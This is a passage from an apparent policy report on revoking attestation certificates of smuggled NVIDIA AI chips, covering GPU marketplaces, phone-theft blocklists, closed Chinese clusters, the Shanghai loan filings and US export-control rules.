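The best-documented case of faked GPUs happened at io.net, a marketplace that was about to reward its suppliers with a new cryptocurrency. In April 2024 its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. The people behind them wanted the rewards. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that some sellers offered virtualized GPUs for this purpose, and that others exploited a leak of user IDs to make nonexistent machines appear in io.net's public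 directory.

To find the fakes, io.net sent heavy jobs to suspicious machines and banned those that couldn't finish them, according to IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*. It also tightened its security, so some suppliers had to restart and update their software before rejoining. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024), a Taiwanese report, says that active GPU connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000 and that genuine suppliers were among those cut off. Nobody has published how many of the 590,000 lost connections were real. A marketplace that turned on certificate checks overnight might lose honest suppliers in the same way until they updated.

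A smuggled H100 would pass io.net's test, because it finishes a heavy job as quickly as a lawful one. It would also pass more refined tests. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that one method for checking GPUs on decentralised networks recomputes samples of their work, and explicitly does not establish which physical chip did it. To catch a diverted chip, a marketplace has to obtain the chip's identity and look it up. io.net now offers attestation that includes a certificate check, but as an optional service for customers' virtual machines.

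Larger marketplaces do not necessarily check more. In *GPU.net*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel reviewed a marketplace of that name with 42 providers and 121,000 listed GPUs. They rated it as underperforming and told it to fix its "security attestation", among other things. In reviews of clouds, this phrase usually refers to an outside audit of a company's security practices, not a cryptographic check of its chips. One of the two machines the reviewers managed to rent came without GPU drivers.

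### Tying a server to a known data center

Attestation shows what a machine is running but not where it is, and customers have their own reason to care about location. Anyone with physical access to a server may be able to extract its attestation keys, as *TEE.fail* demonstrated, so a confidential workload is safer in a guarded data center than in an unsecured location. Cloud servers often carry a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that signs statements about the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposed tying the processor's attestation to evidence from the TPM, so that a customer can confirm that both come from the same physical server and that the server belongs to a particular cloud. The team built the design on Google Cloud machines with Intel's TDX.

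Google has since made a simpler check possible. The evidence from a TDX processor includes an identifier unique to the host platform, and anyone can check whether it belongs to Google in a registry that Google publishes, according to Flashbots, the research company where several of the *Proof of Cloud* researchers work. Intel offers a similar scheme, in which a platform's owner vouches for it. Rezabek (2026) compared Intel's scheme with his own group's design and concluded that neither was enough alone. Intel's is easier to adopt but does not cover the integrity of the host's software, while his group's does but requires deeper integration. Both still require trust in the supply chain.

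For smaller hosts, an industry alliance is building a shared public registry. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* compares it to a car's identification number. Members inspect a machine, link its hardware ID to a location, and add it to the registry only after a group of them approves. The registry is still very small. In December 2025, zkVerify (2025), a member, announced that a sixth machine would be added in the coming weeks.

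All these schemes identify the server by its main processor, and none was designed to catch smuggled GPUs. They could still help, because a customer who insists on a registered server excludes anonymous hosts, including most holders of diverted chips, even if no one has revoked the chips' identities. That requirement also excludes honest small hosts that no registry covers, and it would not catch a diverted GPU installed in a registered server.

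### What a tenant can see through the host

A customer who rents a GPU normally reaches it through software that the host controls, including the driver. Gu and colleagues found that the driver supplies three of the five certificates the verifier checks. The driver can't forge NVIDIA's signatures, but in an ordinary rental, a host with revoked chips could keep one lawful GPU and forward every customer's nonce to it. Each customer would then receive a genuine, current report from a GPU that wasn't running their work.

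Confidential computing makes this much harder because it encrypts the link between the customer's virtual machine and the GPU and prevents the host from getting the keys to the virtual machine's memory, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs (2026)* describes. The customer has to attest the CPU as well as the GPU.

A marketplace could detect forwarding in ordinary rentals by recording the certificate serial number that each GPU presents. If two customers saw the same serial number at the same time on different machines, at least one machine would be using another GPU's identity. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* proposes another check, which a tenant can run without special privileges or a key from NVIDIA. It identifies a GPU by tiny differences in its memory timing and estimates its network location from response times. This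 fingerprint can't be looked up in a revocation list, but a marketplace could record it when attesting a GPU and later detect whether a customer received a different chip. The paper acknowledges that people can evade location estimates based on delay.

### What a contract clause would add

A customer whose check fails can refuse to send its data, but may still owe the rent. The host may also decline to turn on confidential mode, or may attest the machine once and then swap it. A contract clause could cover these cases if it required that:

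1. every GPU attest at the start of the rental and once a day after that, to a verifier the customer chooses;
2. the customer obtain the revocation status directly from the manufacturer;
3. results name each GPU, so that one revoked chip doesn't condemn a server of eight;
4. the host replace a revoked GPU within a set number of hours, with no rent due until it does;
5. the host demand the same terms from anyone who supplies it with capacity.

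The last term matters most for resellers, whose customers have no contract with the company that owns the chips. The daily check is meant to catch revocations issued after a long rental has begun.

A host that has signed such a clause loses rent on each revoked chip, so it has a reason to check chips when it buys them. If the clause only has the host promise that its chips were lawfully exported, the customer can sue if the promise is false, but the clause gives the customer no way to find out whether it is.

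Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* claims that customers now expect continuous remote proof that the machines running their sensitive work are genuine. The group writes attestation standards, so it has an interest in saying this. Banks and hospitals that already use confidential computing probably do expect it. An AI developer renting a thousand GPUs for a training run has a different reason to want this proof. If the host bought smuggled chips, a government may seize them or blacklist the host halfway through the run. That risk is worth paying a little to avoid, but the developer may prefer to ask for references or choose a well-known cloud rather than require attestation.

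### Lenders, insurers and repair firms

Companies now borrow against their GPUs. CoreWeave, a US cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 with NVIDIA chips as collateral.

A lender cares where the chips are because it may have to sell them. Suppose the hypothetical operator borrowed $28 million against its 1,600 chips, at an assumed price of $25,000 each. The chips would be worth $40 million, so the loan would be 70 percent of their value. If 400 are missing, the rest are worth $30 million and the loan is 93 percent of that. The lender therefore has a financial reason to count the chips every quarter, and could have each one sign a nonce instead of accepting a spreadsheet. Such a count would have exposed the missing 400 unless someone forwarded the requests to them, and the lender would have noticed sooner than a regulator with no money at stake.

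A lender has less reason to report diverted chips after it has paid out the loan, because reporting them would reduce the value of its own collateral. It would report them most reliably if the loan contract let it demand early repayment, ahead of other creditors.

An insurer that covers theft could ask for a signed inventory at the start of the policy and again before paying a claim. Revocation would also help the insurer, because thieves have less reason to steal chips that are harder to rent out. Repair firms handle chips that have been removed from servers, and could refuse revoked ones. But a broken chip may be unable to sign a proof of its identity, and the Shenzhen firms that repair banned GPUs have no reason to check.

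### Stolen phones

Mobile networks have refused blocklisted devices for more than two decades. Each phone has an identity number, the IMEI, which the network can bar when the owner reports a theft. Networks share these reports through a global list run by the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. This system is the largest test so far of whether companies that serve a device will refuse it because someone else reported it.

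GSMA's *Mobile Device Theft* (2025) says that in the scheme's early years most operators chose not to install the register needed to block phones, so thieves could sell stolen phones and reconnect them. UK operators agreed in a 2006 charter to block a stolen phone on every UK network within 48 hours of a report. Participation has grown since. Neto (2018) counts more than 39 million numbers on the global list from the Americas, up from fewer than a million in 2014. Cullen International's *Latin American countries promote user registration and measures against handset theft* (2021) found that every country it surveyed in the Americas had a national blocklist.

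The measured effect on theft is disappointing. According to GSMA, about 1 percent of active subscribers at operators that report to the global blocklist still have a phone stolen each year, the same rate as before. Some of those reports concern lost phones or insurance fraud. Every UK network blocks stolen phones, yet people in London reported 80,000 stolen in 2024, up from 64,000 the year before. The Metropolitan Police estimates that 78 percent of stolen phones later connected to networks abroad, according to BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*. *Phone giants under pressure to 'design out' thefts* (Tahir, 2025) reports a police allegation that one smuggling network sent up to 40,000 phones from the UK to China in a year. Theft might have risen further without the blocklist, and no controlled comparison exists. But stolen phones evidently go to places where networks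 don't block them.

Thieves also change a phone's IMEI. Standards required manufacturers to protect the number, but early phones had no good way to do so. According to GSMA, repairs created another weakness. Countries including Turkey and China required a repaired phone to keep its original IMEI, so authorised repairers needed tools that could rewrite it, and criminals sought those tools. GSMA acknowledges that blocking depends on how securely each phone stores its IMEI.

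Colombia has had a phone registry since 2011. ITU (2021), a presentation published by the United Nations telecoms agency, reports that theft there was stable or falling in the medium term. But when two phones share an identity number, it is hard to tell the genuine one from the altered one, so blocking affects honest users, and operators face high costs dealing with complaints. Gumbiner's market-research white paper, *Using IMEI control systems to combat stolen, fraudulent, and counterfeit mobile phones*, calls Colombia's system a success that other countries can copy. *A tracker in your pocket*, by the Colombian digital-rights group Fundación Karisma, argues that no effect on theft could justify the registry's intrusion on privacy. Privacy International's *A Tracker In Your Pocket* adds that sharing the list of stolen phones might work just as well without registering every user.

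An AI chip's identity is harder to fake than a phone's. A network accepts whatever IMEI a phone reports, while faking a chip's signature means extracting a key or forwarding the request to another chip, which takes more skill than rewriting a number. But uneven enforcement between countries is a bigger problem for chips, because a GPU is useful even without a host that checks whether its identity has been revoked, while a phone is of little use without a network.

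An amendment to India's Telecommunication Cyber Security Rules, published on 22 October 2025, requires businesses that deal in used or refurbished phones to check every IMEI against a central database of blacklisted numbers before resale. Department of Telecommunications (2025) confirmed that the rule was in force after the government republished it by mistake and withdrew the second copy. AZB & Partners (2025), an Indian law firm, reads the duty as covering anyone engaged in buying or selling used devices, with a fee for the check. Department of Telecommunications' *Use of ICDR portal under the Telecom Cyber Security Rules* (2026), a circular from August, names the portal for two other parts of the same rule but doesn't mention resale, so it is unclear to what extent dealers have begun running the check. Altering an IMEI can bring up to three years in prison, a fine of 5 million rupees,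 or both, according to Free Press Journal's *IMEI Tampering Can Lead To 3 Years Jail, ₹50 Lakh Fine* (2026).

Someone also has to inspect the dealers. The Local Government Association's *Backbench Business Committee debate on mobile phone theft* (2025) says that English councils' trading standards teams do not routinely visit second-hand phone shops and lack the powers and resources to police a market that includes online platforms. There are fewer dealers in used AI servers, and each sale is worth far more, so inspection would be easier, but gray-market vendors in China would be out of reach.

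### The cost of refusing alone

The running example of 100 rented chips shows why a single host hesitates. GPU.net charged $2.15 an hour for an H100. If customers rent the 100 chips at that price half of the time, they pay 100 × 4,380 hours × $2.15, or about $942,000 a year. If the marketplace keeps 20 percent, it gets about $188,000 and the chips' owner gets about $753,000.

The marketplace starts checking certificates and removes the 100 chips. Their owner moves them to a competitor that doesn't check, and cuts the price by 10 percent to attract customers. The owner loses about $75,000 a year, while the marketplace that removed the chips loses up to $188,000, two and a half times as much.

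A marketplace that refuses revoked GPUs loses less commission if it has other GPUs idle, because some customers will rent those instead. It loses more in a shortage, which is also when buyers most want smuggled chips. The risk of a penalty could persuade it to refuse, but if it thinks it has a 5 percent chance of punishment in a year, the penalty would have to exceed $3.7 million to outweigh the lost commission.

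If most marketplaces refuse revoked chips, the owner might have to halve the price to find customers on the few that still accept them, and would lose $377,000 a year. The marketplaces that refused would lose little business to each other. So the cost of being revoked depends mostly on the best offer that a revoked chip can still get, and one careless marketplace can keep that offer high.

An agreement among hosts is the most direct solution, and the UK phone charter shows that competitors within a country can keep one. Hosts that jointly shut out a supplier might face questions under competition law, but they could reduce that risk if each decided separately, using the manufacturer's public list. Hosts could also share information. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that clouds exchange warning signs about customers who split their work among several providers, much as banks exchange signs of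 fraud. Marketplaces could do the same for suppliers, so that an owner whose chips one marketplace had removed could not open a new account at another.

A company that all the hosts depend on could run the check instead. British politicians now want this for phones. Tahir reports that a parliamentary committee has asked the government to press Apple, Google and Samsung for technical measures, and the police have asked Apple and Google to block stolen phones from their online services worldwide. Those services reach countries where networks don't block stolen phones. NVIDIA has comparable leverage over clouds that want its next generation of chips, and could make certificate checks a condition of supply. It has less leverage over marketplaces, which buy no chips, but it could build a check into the software that marketplaces ask suppliers to install.

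The law can also hold competitors to the same rules, and BIS's 2026 rule on remote access already regulates part of this business. But the law can't bind a marketplace in a country that doesn't cooperate. If the owner of the 100 chips moves them to a marketplace in China, where customers may not care about NVIDIA's revocation list, the owner would lose little from revocation except foreign customers. The owner could also stop renting the chips out and sell them all to someone who wants them for private use.

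## Diverted chips in closed private clusters

A buyer who wants chips only for private use may never deal with anyone who checks a certificate. This is the hardest objection to revocation, and it can be set out in steps:

1. The holder of a closed private cluster is its own relying party, so nobody else decides whether to trust the chips.
2. The chips compute without attestation.
3. The cluster can run with no connection to the outside.
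4. The holder values the chips for its own work, not for what outsiders would pay to use them.
5. Therefore revoking the chips' certificates costs the holder nothing.

Step 1 is true of any closed private cluster by definition. Steps 2 to 4 are claims about how the chips work and what their buyers do with them, and there is evidence on each.

### Running without the manufacturer

Today's chips don't need anyone's permission to compute. NVIDIA calls running an H100 with confidential computing off "Standard NVIDIA H100 operation", and the feature is off by default. When it is on, the user must also set the GPU to its ready state, but a holder who skipped attestation could presumably still do so with the command Google Cloud gives its customers.

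Location checks and expiring licences would change this, but current chips have neither. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) expects that gap to last as long as the chips now in use remain useful.

Running offline is also easy, because NVIDIA supports it for lawful customers with strict security rules. NVIDIA's *Air-Gapped Installations* explains how to maintain its DGX servers without an internet connection. An administrator can copy a full system image to a removable drive, or use a connected computer to copy the software repositories, which may take up 250 gigabytes, and carry the copy to the cluster. The second method works only for upgrades within one major release. NVIDIA's tool for installing GPU software across many servers also supports fully isolated clusters, and AMD's *Air-gapped Installation Guide* covers AMD's chips. A smuggler's customer can follow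 the same steps. Only the connected computer has to reach the vendor's servers, and it can be at another company or in another country.

Some smuggled chips have evidently worked in China for a long time without official service, although NVIDIA argues that data centers can't run well on smuggled chips without its support. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report on Shenzhen's repair firms published by BNN Bloomberg, cites industry sources who said that some H100s and A100s had been running around the clock for years and were failing more often as a result. As far as anyone knows, none of these chips had a revoked certificate, but nothing in the way the chips start up suggests that revocation would have made a difference.

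### Whose work the chips do

Many Chinese buyers seem to want restricted chips for their own work. Outlook India's *Nvidia H200 Chips in China* describes a Reuters review of 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026. In October, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which the US put on its Entity List in 2001, paid a Chinese supplier 874,700 yuan ($123,000) for two H200s. Shenzhen University bought three H100s for 769,800 yuan, and Wuhan University of Technology bought four A100s for 344,000 yuan. Universities that buy so few chips are unlikely to be planning to rent them out.

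The records also show a rental market. Northwestern Polytechnical signed five contracts for computing on restricted chips. Two each gave its cybersecurity school seven months' access to a server with eight H200s for about 441,000 yuan. That is about 11 yuan per chip-hour if the servers were available around the clock. Another award listed H800 capacity at 10 yuan per chip-hour.

These suppliers have outside customers, so step 4 is not true of them, but revocation would still hardly affect them. A university that US rules normally bar from getting an H200 has no reason to turn one down because NVIDIA has revoked the chip's certificate. The objection therefore holds even when the holder has outside customers, as long as its customers, suppliers and lenders ignore NVIDIA's list.

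The records don't prove that any particular chip was diverted, and they contain little information about where the suppliers got the processors or where the rented servers are. NVIDIA could lawfully sell the A800 and H800 to China until October 2023, and since January 2026 the US has considered some H200 exports case by case, though institutions on the Entity List still face denial. NVIDIA opened its certificate status service for the H100, and the A100 and A800 belong to the generation before it, so they may have no certificate that NVIDIA could usefully revoke.

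Larger projects are weaker evidence, because many are only plans. NDTV's *$3 Billion In Chinese AI Projects At Risk After Nvidia CEO Resigns* reports a second Reuters review, which examined more than 150 documents and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) that specified restricted NVIDIA chips. That total includes buildings, power systems and plans that may never go ahead. HeadTopics' repost of the review, *Nvidia-Powered AI Data Centres Surge in China Despite US Export Controls*, describes a tender for a center in Gansu province that called for about 3,072 processors, but the tender doesn't show whether they arrived. The Wuxi city government, however, announced in March 2025 that an H800 cluster there was already operating.

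A Bloomberg investigation in July 2025 found that Chinese companies planned to install about 115,000 H100s and H200s, mostly in Xinjiang, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). People familiar with the black market also doubted that any network could smuggle that many.

### What a closed cluster needs from outside

A cluster that runs offline can still depend on outsiders over several years. The table lists what such a cluster needs, how a holder in China could get each item, and what revocation would change.

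| Need | Where a holder in China can get it | What revocation would change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers, firmware and libraries | Public downloads, or a copy from another company | Nothing, unless new versions refuse revoked chips |
| Newly released AI programs | The usual sources, while they still support the installed libraries | Nothing, with the same exception |
| Repairs | Local firms | Nothing, since NVIDIA already cannot repair these chips in China |
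| Spare parts | Repair firms, and probably other broken servers | Little |
| Buyers for used chips | Local resellers | A lower price, if buyers care |
| Loans | Chinese banks and leasing companies | Weaker collateral, if the resale price falls |

The best evidence on repairs comes from two Shenzhen firms that Reuters interviewed. One charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per GPU and has a test room for 256 servers that imitates its customers' data centers. The other can repair up to 200 chips a month and charges about 10 percent of each chip's original price. The firms replace broken parts and fix faults in memory and circuit boards. Repairing these GPUs is legal in China, although both firms asked Reuters not to name them.

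Repair is a minor expense for the 300 diverted chips in the running example. The chips cost about 77 million yuan ($10.8 million) at Shenzhen University's price of 256,600 yuan per H100. Industry sources told Reuters that an NVIDIA GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs a repair, so 300 chips would need 60 to 150 repairs a year. Those repairs would cost between 600,000 and 3 million yuan a year, or at most 4 percent of the purchase price.

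Finding enough repairers could be harder. At the same rate, Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips would need between 93,000 and 233,000 repairs a year. If each of the dozen or so firms Reuters counted could repair 500 chips a month, as the busiest one claimed, together they could repair 72,000 a year. Unless capacity has grown greatly since mid-2025, or most of the chips are still too new to fail, some holders would have to wait or go without repairs.

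Revocation would add little to this shortage. NVIDIA cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, whether or not it has revoked their certificates. In other countries, it usually replaces defective GPUs under a warranty that normally lasts three years, so a front company in Malaysia could return a chip that broke in China as if it were its own. A revoked certificate would give NVIDIA grounds to refuse the replacement, but so would a list of diverted chips' serial numbers.

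Diverted chips are also easy to resell in China. GZERO Media notes that US law has no force there and that vendors may sell the chips freely. Τα Νέα's *Τα πανίσχυρα B200 της Nvidia καταλήγουν στην Κίνα παρά τις απαγορεύσεις* (2025), a Greek newspaper's account of a Financial Times analysis, adds that receiving and reselling them is legal in China if the import duties have been paid. The analysis found that more than $1 billion of NVIDIA chips were smuggled into China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls in 2025. The B200 was the most sought-after, and distributors in provinces such as Guangdong and Zhejiang offered it to companies that supply data centers.

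### The Shanghai loan filings

In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed NVIDIA's Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project. The US has never allowed anyone to export these chips to China without a licence. The report, which The Straits Times ran in Singapore as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, linked the site to Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed.

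Bloomberg found the hardware listed in loan documents. Shanghai Shuoyao, one of the two firms, borrowed 96 million yuan from Shanghai Innovation Bank and offered as collateral a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs that can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. The other, Shanghai Kezhan, borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing company owned by a Shanghai government agency. The documents for that loan describe a GB200 server, which also uses Blackwell chips. Shanghai Innovation Bank also lent 200 million yuan to a third company, Shanghai Longjie, against restricted NVIDIA chips of the older Hopper generation.

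The bank's filing included a serial number for the GB300 rack. Bloomberg entered it in a public warranty database, which identified the maker as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds servers around NVIDIA's chips. Gigabyte declined to say who first bought the rack or when. Most of the other hardware was harder to trace. Shanghai Kezhan, for example, disclosed 32 servers with H200s but gave no serial numbers.

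Bloomberg could not establish how the rack reached Shanghai and says it has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted NVIDIA hardware to the site. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Shanghai Shuoyao has confirmed that it provides services to Megaspeed but calls their relationship "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". It is unclear whether the US had approved the shipments of the older Hopper servers that Longjie disclosed.

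The loans weaken the case for relying on lenders to enforce revocation. These lenders evidently recorded their collateral, but Bloomberg points out that they knew the hardware was restricted, and they lent anyway. If a borrower defaulted, the lender could sell the chips inside China, where a revoked certificate might not lower the price much.

Lenders would care if the price did fall. Suppose a bank has lent 70 percent of what a borrower's chips are worth. If revocation cut the chips' resale price by 24 percent, the loan would equal 92 percent of their value, and the bank might ask for repayment or more collateral. After a 3 percent cut, it would equal only 72 percent.

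### How much value revocation removes

The 24 percent figure comes from a simple calculation. Divide the value a chip yields over its lifetime into what the holder gets from its own work and what it gets from outsiders, such as rental customers and later buyers. Then:

*share of value lost = outsiders' share × share of outside uses that checks block*

If outside uses make up 30 percent of the chips' value and checks block 80 percent of those uses, revocation removes 24 percent of the value (0.30 × 0.80). If the 300 chips are worth the 77 million yuan that their holder paid, revocation would cost the holder about 18 million yuan and leave it with chips worth more than 58 million.

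| Share of value from outsiders | Loss if checks block 80% | Loss if checks block 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 30% | 24% | 3% |
| 60% | 48% | 6% |

Nobody has measured either input. The university contracts and the Shanghai loans suggest that checks in China would block a share much closer to 10 percent than to 80 percent. The outsiders' share is also small for a holder that does all its own computing and sells the chips only when they are old.

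The calculation also probably overstates the effect on resale. The next buyer may also run a closed cluster, and would pay for the work the chips can do there. Revocation threatens only the part of the price that reflects renting the chips out or reselling them again.

### Deterrence through the resale price

Supporters of revocation can reply that it may still deter smuggling by lowering the price buyers will pay. Even a small cut can matter, because it comes out of the smuggler's profit, which is only part of the price.

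Two reported prices help show how much Nvidia's Hopper servers cost in China. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, cites one person as saying that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. The other price comes from the Shanghai investigation. In May 2025, Shanghai Kezhan received goods from Malaysia that a customs record listed as storage chassis at $264,108 each, or about 1.9 million yuan. Bloomberg noted that this was too much for a storage chassis but within the range for Hopper servers.

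Suppose a smuggler can get an H200 server into China for 1.9 million yuan and sell it for 6 million, for a gross profit of 4.1 million. A 24 percent discount would reduce the price to about 4.6 million and the profit to 2.7 million, which is a third less but still enough to attract smugglers. At the previous year's price of about 2 million yuan, the same discount would have turned a profit of 100,000 into a loss of 400,000. These figures are rough, since a declared customs value may not be what anyone paid, but they suggest that revocation deters smuggling less during a shortage, when margins are high, than when chips are plentiful.

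Any discount on revoked chips could also shrink, because the chips would be a bargain for buyers with closed clusters, who lose nothing by the revocation. If there were enough of these buyers, they would bid the price up to nearly that of an unrevoked chip.

The holder of the 300 chips has already paid for them, so a lower resale price can't undo that purchase and may encourage the holder to keep them longer. A lower price can still help deter people from diverting sold chips that haven't yet been diverted. In the example, these are 1,200 of the operator's 1,600 chips, since 300 are in the closed cluster and 100 are on the marketplace.

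### Evidence when a revoked chip surfaces

Diverted chips can leave a closed cluster when the holder sells them, sends them abroad for repair, or goes bankrupt and loses them to a lender. If the manufacturer had already revoked their certificates, anyone who then checked a chip's identity would discover that it had been diverted. The revocation date would make it harder for a later seller to claim ignorance, and investigators could use the manufacturer's records to trace the chips back to the first buyer.

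Revocation works for chips already sold, provided they have certificates and someone has identified them as diverted. In the case of the Shanghai rack, Gigabyte and NVIDIA could probably use the serial number in the loan filing to work out which 72 GPUs went into it, and NVIDIA could then revoke their certificates. The rack's owner might not notice, but US prosecutors or a friendly government could use the evidence against whoever exported the rack, if the exporter is within their reach.

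However, Bloomberg's reporters used an ordinary serial number in the Shanghai case, and they could not have matched it to a revocation list, which contains certificates. NVIDIA would help outsiders more by letting them look up a server's serial number to see whether any of its chips had been revoked, much as the warranty database let them look up the server's maker. They would then not have to rely on a company like Gigabyte to answer questions about its customers.

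Investigators also have to learn that the cluster exists. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments look for hidden data centers through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They argue that whistleblower programs are ready to use, but that their success depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal those people are. Their analysis concerns projects that use thousands of chips for months. The 300 chips would fill 38 servers, which a handful of people could run, so a loan filing or a public tender may be as likely as an employee to expose such a cluster.

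### Firmware that needs renewal

An expiring licence is the only reply that addresses step 2 of the objection, because the chip would stop computing unless its licence was renewed from outside. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests such licences for exports to countries where theft or re-export is a particular risk. A repair shop in Shenzhen couldn't keep the chip running unless it had the issuer's signing key or had broken the lock.

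*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends periodic authorization, but with the more modest aim of reducing the number of smuggled chips that work rather than achieving perfect security. It predicts that the effect will grow as locked chips replace older ones. Given that aim, a lock that stopped small resellers and universities would be worthwhile even if a government laboratory could break it. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

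Licences would not affect the chips already in China, because their holders would not install the new firmware. Baker and colleagues describe monitoring devices that could be attached to existing chips, but someone would have to let inspectors into the building to install them. The 300 chips would keep working until they wore out or newer ones made them too expensive to run, unless the manufacturer had built in a licence check before selling them.

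## Legal duties to check before selling, hosting or using a chip

No US law requires anyone to check a chip's certificate before selling, hosting or using the chip. No other country is known to have such a law either, though India now makes dealers in used phones check each phone's identification number. A published revocation can therefore create legal duties only through rules that governments wrote for other purposes. The most important is the EAR's ban on dealing in illegally exported goods. The ban applies only to people who know of the illegal export, so a revocation can trigger it only by giving them that knowledge.

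### A ban that follows the chip

General Prohibition Ten of the EAR forbids anyone to sell, buy, finance, store, transport, use or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. This covers nearly everyone who handles a diverted chip, even if they took no part in the diversion. A reseller sells it, a cloud provider uses it, a repair shop services it, a colocation site arguably stores it, and a bank that lends against it may be financing it.

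The ban also applies abroad. An advanced chip made in Taiwan with American technology stays subject to the EAR even after someone builds it into a foreign server (National Law Review, 2026). A reseller in Kuala Lumpur who knowingly sells a diverted H100 therefore breaks US law, even if they have never dealt with an American company. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors first have to get hold of the defendant. If they can't, the main US sanction is to restrict the reseller's future supply through the Entity List.

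The EAR define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. BIS also publishes examples of "red flags", such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's needs or a customer who declines the installation that normally comes with a product. A company may generally rely on what its customer says unless it sees a red flag, in which case it has to inquire. If its doubts remain, it should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS.

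So a seller with no reason for suspicion has no duty to look up a chip's certificate. The ban on self-blinding does not change this, because it targets companies that block information they would otherwise receive, for example by telling sales staff not to ask where servers are going.

### Whether a revocation gives someone knowledge

Suppose NVIDIA revokes an H100's certificate and states publicly that the chip was diverted. A marketplace checks the chip, sees the revocation and lists the chip for rent anyway. A prosecutor would say that the marketplace knew the chip was diverted. NVIDIA has the sales records and can usually learn more about a chip's path than a marketplace can. In the running example, 400 of the 420 revocations are correct, or about 95 percent, which is a high probability on any reading.

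The marketplace could answer that a chip's certificate can be revoked without the chip having been illegally exported. A manufacturer may revoke a certificate because a key leaked, and the revocation entry may give no reason or only the vague code "privilege withdrawn". Even a stolen chip may never have left the country.

The 95 percent figure can also mislead, because all 20 wrongly revoked chips are with the lawful operator and all the correctly revoked ones are elsewhere. A customer who concluded that a revoked chip had been diverted would always be wrong at that operator and always right at the marketplace. A revocation is a good reason for a host to ask questions, and how much more it proves should depend on what the host already knows about the chip's holder. A host that asks, gets no convincing explanation and keeps hosting the chip would have a weak defence.

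A marketplace that never checked NVIDIA's revocation list probably has the better argument that it did not know a chip was listed, unless it had another reason for suspicion, such as a supplier who undercuts everyone and refuses to let the chips attest. The government could argue that the list is public and takes seconds to check, so skipping it is wilful avoidance. But wilful avoidance normally implies some suspicion, and without red flags the marketplace had no duty to investigate. NVIDIA's list also lacks the legal status of the Entity List, which BIS publishes in the Federal Register. By statute, publication there counts as notice to everyone affected, whether or not they read it.

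A key broker that checks certificates automatically will log any that are revoked, so its owner could hardly claim not to know. Switching the check off afterwards would look like self-blinding. A competitor that never installed a verifier faces less legal risk, so as the law stands, a cautious lawyer could advise a host not to start checking.

BIS already publishes one list, the Unverified List, that does not require proof of wrongdoing. It names foreign companies for which BIS could not complete an end-use check for reasons outside the US government's control. A company can be listed, for example, because it could not show what had happened to the goods, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. When the list began in 2002, BIS said it was meant partly as guidance on red flags. A certificate hold on a chip that its owner cannot produce would closely resemble such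 a listing.

In May 2025, BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaching General Prohibition Ten, because Huawei had probably obtained them in violation of US controls. The warning covered whole models, so a buyer could tell from the product's name whether it applied. BIS could issue a similar notice saying it will treat a revocation for diversion as a red flag. That would settle much of the argument about hosts who have seen a revocation entry, but it would not require anyone else to check for one.

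### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

The newest rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does impose checks, but on customers. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they are not allowed to buy. According to BIS's announcement (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the work. The rule took effect on publication, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

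The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center outside the United States if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, computing power above a threshold to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, added up across all the chips concerned.

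National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, 334 B200s or four racks of 72 B300s would cross the threshold. The hypothetical operator's 1,200 lawful chips come to about 19 million TPP, so it could rent 757 of them to Chinese companies and stay just under the limit. It might still need a licence under an older section, 744.23, which BIS now says covers chips exported for a data center where one Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. By that reading, a single Chinese customer using 601 of the 1,200 chips would be enough for the section to apply.

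An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites, because BIS counts "linked" data centers together if they share resources and workloads. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule does not make clear whether an operator must add up what it provides to separate Chinese customers.

**Customer checks.** A supplier is expected to find out how the data center screens its customers and whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The inquiry can also cover whether a customer outside those countries trains models for a company inside them. The rule works like a hard-fail check, which treats a missing answer as a bad one. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS treats that as a red flag that "presumptively" gives the supplier knowledge, and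 the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping.

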